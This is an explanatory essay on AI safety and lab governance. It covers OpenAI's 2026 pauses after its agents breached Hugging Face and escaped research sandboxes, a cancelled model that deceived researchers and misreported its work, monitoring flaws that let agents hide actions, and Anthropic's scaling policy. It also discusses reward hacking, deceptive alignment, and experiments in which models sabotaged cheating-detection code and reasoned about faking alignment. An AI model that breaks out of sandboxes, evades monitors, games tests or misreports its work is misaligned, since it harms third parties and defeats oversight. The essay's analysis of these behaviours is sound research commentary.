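OpenAI first slowed down on a significant scale in 2026. In July, during a test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release, while it strengthened security and monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its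 Preparedness Framework, which sets out the precautions that different dangerous abilities require.

A month later, a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, this time for eleven days. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments, and they succeeded. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents had found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut the models off from the internet, and resumed training on 1 October.

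OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had described further weaknesses that a review had found earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, much as it had reserved the right to judge when the Charter applied.

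In a separate decision, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did better than earlier ones at long tasks without human help, but it was worse at keeping to what users had asked for. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI shelved it at the end of September, the day before its annual developer conference.

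OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for these decisions, besides fear of catastrophe. Agents that break into other companies' systems expose it to lawsuits, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Customers also don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. But a company that cared only about short-term results would have been tempted to release the model with a warning, and OpenAI gave up some time in a close contest with Anthropic.

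OpenAI gave up little by scrapping the earlier release. It kept the underlying model for later versions, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back the earlier model partly because of how it described its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra still had this problem. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so similar scores may conceal worse behaviour. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability that Good had expected to set off an intelligence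 explosion.

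## Anthropic: working at the frontier because others would

Dario Amodei, who had overseen research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues five years after OpenAI's founders set out to build a rival to Google. In 2021 the seven founded Anthropic to compete with OpenAI. The other six were his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

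### Why they left

The founders have said more about their aims than about what was wrong at OpenAI. CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* reports only that they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine. The risks then made him wonder whether to work in the field at all, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper on how AI systems go wrong. He decided that the danger of AI depended on who built it, so a company that built it carefully could make the whole industry safer.

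In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critic of the company writes that the group left after "a bitter dispute with their executives". ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be* attributes the departure "at least partially" to worry about AGI and about how OpenAI was operating. These accounts are compatible, since people who think a technology might be catastrophic have good reason to quarrel about who runs the company that makes it. Musk's lawsuit made private emails between OpenAI's founders public, but there is much less evidence about this split, so it's hard to say how much of the quarrel was about safety and how much about power or money.

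In 2019, several of the people who later left worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when its developers make it larger and train it on more data. They then led the work on GPT-3, partly to act on that result and partly because they thought an AI that could read and write would be easier to teach about human values. They knew better than almost anyone how easily other companies could keep scaling up their models.

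### Three guesses about how hard alignment is

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the strategy that followed. The company expected AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks fairly soon, perhaps within a decade, but allowed that all of this might be wrong. It described three scenarios for how hard it would be to make such systems safe, and didn't claim to know which was right.

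In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. These include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. The main dangers are then misuse, lost jobs and shifts of power between countries. Anthropic's safety research would matter less, and the company might turn to helping governments with those problems.

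In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks, look for safe ways to train powerful systems, and share those methods with other developers.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then gather the best evidence it could that safety methods don't work, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop development. If the problem were only nearly hopeless, Anthropic might instead support a halt while researchers kept trying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks humanity is already in roughly this position.

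The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can look the same until very late, because a model that is only pretending to be safe also does well in tests. If a safe model and a deceptive one are equally likely, and the safe one passes a set of tests 95 per cent of the time and the deceptive one 90 per cent, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 per cent to about 51. If researchers could also look inside the model and catch half the deceptive ones that would otherwise pass, a pass would raise that probability to about 68 per cent.

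Anthropic put so much effort into interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal workings, because it thought other approaches could hardly tell the two scenarios apart. The company called this work a "big, risky bet" and hoped eventually to inspect a model as programmers review code.

The rest of the research was similarly mixed. Some teams looked for better ways to train models, for example by having AI help people supervise AI, or by rewarding a model for sensible steps as well as for a successful result. Others tried to show that these methods fail. They planned to train small, harmless models to deceive people, so they could study deception before it appeared in a dangerous system. Anthropic compared the two groups to the blue and red teams in a military exercise.

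This programme makes sense for people who are unsure how hard alignment is, and who think their work is most likely to make a difference in the intermediate scenario. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would see no point in most of it, and anyone sure that alignment is easy would have little reason to spend money on the red team.

But Anthropic's bets interfere with one another, which makes spreading them less effective. Anthropic builds powerful models to do research that would help in the intermediate scenario, but in the pessimistic scenario that work brings the disaster closer. The company would then also be responsible for announcing that nobody should build its own product, and in 2023 it gave no test for deciding when the evidence was strong enough to do so.

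### The case for building the most powerful models

Anthropic justified building frontier models, the most capable of their time, first by arguing that safety research needs them. The company thought that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, that methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models, and that nobody could prove large models dangerous without having some. Renting access from another company wouldn't be enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its internal workings or retrain it.

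That is convincing for only some of the work. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had begun with image models and small language models, and the plan to train deceptive models was deliberately limited to less powerful ones. Scientists inside Google or OpenAI could also study large models without founding a competitor, though they would depend on their employers' goodwill.

The next premise is that others will build these systems anyway. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Altman used much the same premise in 2015 to justify OpenAI. Both arguments leave out the possibility that one more laboratory could bring AGI closer.

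The argument also depends on a careful leader being able to change how everyone else behaves. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean hurrying to build a safe AI before someone builds an unsafe one. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

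There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. The companies' adoption of these frameworks shows that competitors copied a document and some safeguards, but not that they became willing to give up much for safety.

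### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Anthropic saw this objection from the beginning. It finished training the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable.

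Some people took this as a promise never to push the frontier forward. A commenter on LessWrong, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls following up what he thought was a breach, and says many employees disputed that it was one. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, and Amodei admitted "a real tension". He said a leading company has more influence on the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

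Nathan Calvin, who had criticised a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, listed reasons to doubt the company's caution. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost Anthropic something, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US Department of Defense. Thezvi agreed that these choices were expensive but thought circumstances had forced several of them.

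A company can make sacrifices for safety and still bring AGI closer, so neither list settles the question. The answer depends on whether Anthropic's contribution to safety makes up for the lost time. Suppose AGI would have taken ten years to arrive without Anthropic and takes eight with it. The company's research and example would then have to raise the amount of useful safety work done each year by more than a quarter for more of it to be done before AGI than without Anthropic.

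Nobody knows either number. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that this is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are far from adequate. He also points out that Amodei concedes the Race to the Top works to some extent from second place. This point is more damaging, because a company that only wanted to set an example could have stayed slightly behind.

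### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's company later became, but it also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but the directors they appoint outnumber the rest.

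Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic also gave its seven founders a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. Once most of them have gone, the share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover slower, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

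These arrangements protect Anthropic well against outside investors, the danger that worried DeepMind's founders after they sold to Google, but they protect the public less well against Anthropic's own founders. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused to let one man hold a majority at OpenAI. Anthropic divides that power among seven people, which makes a dictator less likely but still leaves a lot of control with a small group who chose one another.

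The trustees are supposed to be the check on them. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. OpenAI's board fell in 2023 because nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive, and Anthropic's staff would have legal power as well as the threat to leave.

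### A promise to pause

Anthropic's most distinctive safeguard was a written promise about its own behaviour. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. The company wrote that the policy might require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to make them safe (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

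The promise in OpenAI's Charter would have applied only if OpenAI judged that a careful rival was about to succeed, whereas Anthropic's promise depended only on its own models and safeguards.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 protections because its evaluators thought the model might help novices make biological weapons. To meet that standard, the company had built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic later said the policy had pushed it to develop them.

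Anthropic was also loosening the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would never build a model without knowing what the next one required. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company answered that it had at least defined which abilities would require ASL-4. Its record of changes shows it had dropped the promise in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. That may be right, but it's hard to rely on a promise the company can withdraw shortly before it applies.

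### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of its competitors, and to pause if it couldn't. The new version replaces this promise with a list of precautions the company plans to take whatever other companies do, and a list of stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the stricter precautions] unilaterally".

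Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and its own are worse.

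That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the kind that most worried the founders of these organisations. In such a race, Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on the risks, with outside review for highly capable models, but it doesn't promise to stop.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it couldn't show that they were safe, but those results weren't enough to show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some precautions may also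 be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND says a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company's shorter explanation to the press, which included "heightened competition".

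This follows naturally from the case for founding Anthropic. If the world is safer with the company at the frontier, then it's less safe when the company stops. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew this one while saying that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The company deserves some credit for rewriting the policy openly, since it could have kept the promise in name by making the higher levels easy to satisfy.

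People also disagree about how firm the promise had been. An employee who defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if competitors didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The LessWrong commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was doing so, and had urged him to hold it to the commitment. Anyone who joined Anthropic or defended it on that understanding has a fair complaint, even if the policy allowed the change.

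### From warning to slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), though he did not consider failure inevitable. He argued that theorists who treat catastrophe as the near-certain result of building superintelligence make a hidden assumption that an AI will be fixed on a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky complained that Amodei was attacking a straw man, and a reader quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology* thought the supposed assumption was a carefully argued conclusion.

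At that point Amodei wanted governments to intervene as narrowly as they could. Anthropic had supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, but Claude Mythos Preview then showed how much damage a model skilled at hacking might do. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June he was calling for compulsory outside testing and for an agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

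In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, including at Anthropic, and this could move too fast for people to understand the results. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He said similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet.

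He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would first give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, which might require the US government to exempt them from antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. He called the plan "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to an open letter of that name. The plan would let companies keep training new models, unlike the halt that MIRI wants.

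Amodei still thought the many people who asked for a pause in 2023 had been wrong. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei has a point about research, since Anthropic's best evidence about misbehaviour comes from recent models. But his second and third steps depend on laws, treaties and ways of checking compliance, which take years to arrange, and governments could have started on them in 2023. That year Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries.

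The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but the governments he needed did not. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development.

People who shared Amodei's fear had a different complaint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei agreed with Coxon about nearly everything except what to do. The only step Anthropic would take alone was to let others watch it, while slowing down always depended on somebody else.

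### What Anthropic did next

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

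This is much more than outsiders had before, but Anthropic first sought significant control over what they could publish, and it still chooses its own inspectors. The restriction on model design could also matter, because details a company regards as trade secrets may be relevant to whether a model is dangerous.

The prospectus Anthropic filed that month was less encouraging. In thezvi's reading, it describes using AI to improve AI as central to the business and treats pacing as something the company would not do alone.

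About a month later Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. In the essay Amodei also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

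Anthropic immediately adopted one such limit, committing to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

A 14-day wait is very short compared with the time AI saves. METR had found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If work that used to take 240 days now takes 120, a 14-day wait gives back about an eighth of the time saved, while the wait Amodei recommended would give back between half and three-quarters. He argued that even the short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. He still rejected a general pause, but wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

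## How the feared failure changed, from a badly written goal to a goal nobody chose

The paperclip maximiser dates from a time when people expected to program an AI's goal and feared they would write the wrong one. Companies now train AI systems instead. A computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until the network scores well on some measure, and nobody writes a goal into it. As training replaced programming, the original fear split into three.

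People can specify a goal wrongly. Nate Soares illustrated this in a 2017 talk with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The order left out nearly everything else Mickey cared about. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett (2023) quotes the talk in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

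A system can also exploit the measure its developers use in training. The standard example is a boat in a video game, which OpenAI described in 2016.

A system can also acquire a different goal from the one its developers intended even when the reward measures the right thing. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin at the end of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it happened to bump into it. The reward had always been for reaching the coin, but during training, heading for the end of the level had earned the same reward, so training did not favour one goal over the other.

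### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, describes an agent they trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives no points for progress round the course, only for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the racing well enough.

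The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Suppose a boat hits 30 targets on its way to the finish, where the game ends. A boat that circles the lagoon instead, hitting three targets on each circuit, matches that total after ten circuits and keeps scoring.

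DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent for steps towards a result because it would rarely reach the result by accident. A safe way of doing this exists. The designer gives every position a value Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent only for the change:

payment = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position).

This method takes away on the way back whatever reward a boat gained on the way out, so a boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The targets in CoastRunners, by contrast, gave points again on every circuit. But the method only stops the extra rewards from distorting the final reward. The designer must still get the final reward right, which is easy when the goal is to cross a finishing line but very hard when it is to give honest advice.

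As with the paperclip maximiser, the boat's simple objective led to an absurd result without anyone intending harm. The boat is much weaker evidence for the rest of the paperclip story. Trial and error had reinforced whatever earned the agent points, but it had no plan to protect its score from its programmers and no use for resources outside the game.

Amodei and Clark suggested that an agent could imitate human players, learn from people's ratings of its behaviour, or work out a sensible reward from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that a learned reward can be wrong. For example, an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries only a small penalty might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

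### From accidents to learned goals

Six months earlier, Amodei, Christopher Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. It might experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or fail in a building unlike the one where it had trained. Its owners might be unable to check its work often enough to correct it.

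None of this requires an intelligence explosion, and researchers could test remedies on small systems straight away. Machine-learning engineers who thought superintelligence was nonsense could now work on the problem too, because they still wanted robots that didn't cheat. But most of the paper traces the trouble to something outside the machine, such as a poor reward or too little supervision.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, described how training could produce a system with a goal nobody chose. Training searches for a network that scores well, and such a network might itself search for ways to reach a goal. The training process would select that network for its results, whatever its goal was. Natural selection similarly favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who want sex and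 use contraception.

This led them to divide alignment in two. Outer alignment, which failed in CoastRunners, means that the measure used in training matches what people want. Inner alignment, which failed in CoinRun, means that the system's own goal matches that measure.

Their most worrying case was deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has a goal that extends beyond its current task, understands that training will alter it if it scores badly, and expects training to end. Its best plan is then to behave as its developers want for now and pursue its own goal later. Yudkowsky had long argued that a weak AI might behave well whatever its goal, and deceptive alignment described how ordinary training could produce such an AI without anyone intending it.

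In 2019 the account was theoretical. Hubinger and his colleagues had no example of a deceptively aligned system. A network can also score well through many habits, without having anything that should be called a goal.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that an AI catastrophe probably would not involve a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the first half of the alternative he described, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and what they can't measure gradually loses out. A police force, for example, might reduce reported crime without preventing crime. This is the same failure as in the boat race, but across a whole society, and there is no single moment when anyone would sound an alarm.

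In the second half, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems. These patterns can come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown. Many systems from many companies could fail in this way, so a single project could not prevent it just by being careful. A gradual decline would give people more time to respond than an overnight takeover, but they would rely on measurements to detect it, and the systems would be learning to score well on those same measurements.

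### Were the paperclips always about this?

Yudkowsky now says that the paperclip story was about a goal an AI acquired in training. People usually read it as a story about an AI that is told to make paperclips and obeys too well. *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a LessWrong discussion from January 2023, quotes his complaint on Twitter in October 2022 that the lesson people drew from this reading was "false and not valuable". LessWrong's own entry, renamed *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, relays his account that the developers aimed at some other goal and the AI's internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The squiggles are tiny molecular shapes, which illustrate that the result need not be anything a person would think to ask for.

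The early texts don't support this version of events. In his 2003 message, Yudkowsky did not explain how the machine got its goal, and said only that the goal seems stupid to beings with human morality. Bostrom was describing a badly specified goal, since he blamed the programmers and warned that we should "be careful about what we wish for". Yudkowsky's 2001 book, *Creating Friendly AI*, was also about goals that somebody designs, because in it he explained how to design a benevolent "goal architecture".

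Yudkowsky was worried about learned goals by 2006, though. That June he argued on the SL4 mailing list with Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness and then value it. Yudkowsky replied that the problem he had raised was "general to supervised learning and reinforcement", and Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. In 2008 Yudkowsky published the example of an AI that pursues smiles as a stand-in for happiness and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He deserves credit for taking the problem seriously before neural networks had achieved much, but his 2006 argument came three years after the paperclip message.

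On another occasion he described the original point more broadly, saying that a superintelligence's goal might be best satisfied by a world that people would find almost worthless. This fits the 2003 message well and is true whether somebody wrote the goal or the machine learned it. One reader in the 2023 discussion wondered why he had waited about a decade to correct such a popular misreading. Perhaps the difference didn't seem important while everyone expected the first AGI to have a programmed goal.

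### The dispute over language models

Language models gave people a new reason to reread the old essays. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a person who wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. The wish comes true, but she isn't safe. To get what they want, the person would have to mention her life, her health and many other things. When somebody remarked in 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." By 2023 GPT-4 could understand most English sentences but was nowhere near controlling Earth's destiny.

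Barnett argued that GPT-4's behaviour should make MIRI more hopeful. He said MIRI had presented specifying human values as a hard problem, and by "specifying" he meant producing a usable function that rates how good any outcome is. GPT-4 answers moral questions sensibly, in a form its developers can read and use, and it generally does what people mean rather than what they literally ask. Barnett concluded that this part of alignment had turned out easier than MIRI expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of them.

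MIRI's members replied that understanding values had never been the difficulty, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. Soares wrote that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind "at anything at all", rather than choosing what to point it at. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had earlier written an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett reads that essay differently. He thinks Bensinger's genie cares intensely about the exact goal its programmers gave it, and is indifferent only to what they meant by it.

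MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports both sides. In it, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to work out its operators' intentions might not share them, just as people who learn why evolution made sex pleasant don't give up contraceptives. In the same passage, MIRI called writing those intentions in code "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, and proposed that machines learn them. MIRI had therefore always distinguished between a system knowing what its operators want and caring about it, but Barnett is right that MIRI thought both were hard. Bensinger conceded part of the point, saying neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well before it matched people at science.

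It is less clear how much hope this justifies. A function that rates ordinary outcomes about as well as a person does may fail when a powerful system searches for the outcome with the highest rating. Suppose the function badly overrates one outcome in 10,000. A user who considers ten options will almost never encounter an overrated one, but a system that considers a million will find about a hundred. If those have the highest ratings, the system will choose one of them. Like the boat, it would get a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. Barnett answers that the early essays only asked for a machine with ordinary human judgement. That may be a fair reading, but it doesn't make the function safe to maximise.

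A year later he wrote that he had been careless with his wording but had not changed his mind. He restated his case more simply, saying that around 2015 many people expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly, with terrible results, whereas language models usually do what their users intend. This is plainly right about how a chatbot handles an everyday request. It is less certain for systems that developers train for long periods to achieve results, because that training rewards the result and not an understanding of what the user intended.

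### When a model learns to cheat

Two experiments in 2025 tested what else a model learns when it learns reward hacking, which means exploiting the measure used to score it. For *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues wrote more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a scoring rule rather than a reader, and trained several language models on them. The models then cheated in new situations, and the most capable one, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had shown the models how to cheat instead of letting them discover it in realistic training.

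Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and its behaviour in unrelated safety tests worsened at about the same time, although nobody had trained it to behave badly there. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned.

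Ordinary safety training, which used conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results by adding a line to the training instructions that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

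That result is hard to explain if exploiting a measure is enough to corrupt a model. It seems to matter whether the model learns to cheat in a context where cheating is forbidden. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may associate breaking one rule with the kind of character who breaks others. None of the early stories predicted this. The paperclip maximiser pursues one goal everywhere, whereas this model picked up a collection of bad tendencies that a single sentence could largely prevent.

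The experiment started artificially because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks vulnerable to it. It shows that misconduct can spread in this way, but does not measure how often this happens in the models that companies sell.

### A wrong goal, or no consistent goal

All three versions of the failure suppose that a system does the wrong thing fairly consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked whether real failures look like that. They gave models the same problems many times and divided the errors into bias, which is the mistake a model makes on average, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next:

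error = bias² + variance.

They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A system that reliably pursues a wrong goal would have high bias and low incoherence. Incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent on easy problems, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

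However, incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the errors from both bias and variance fall. If a small model has 8 units of error from bias and 2 from variance, its incoherence is 20 per cent. A larger model with 1 unit of each has an incoherence of 50 per cent. Most of the problems also had correct answers that the models were trying to give. A model's inconsistency on hard science questions is weak evidence of whether it would be consistent in evading a check on its work.

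Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a failure between a badly written goal and a goal nobody chose. Current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a program that just returns the answers a test expects, or playing down problems in their own work. This behaviour is "still somewhat incoherent", but it increasingly resembles a general drive to do well in training and evaluations.

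### The attack on Hugging Face

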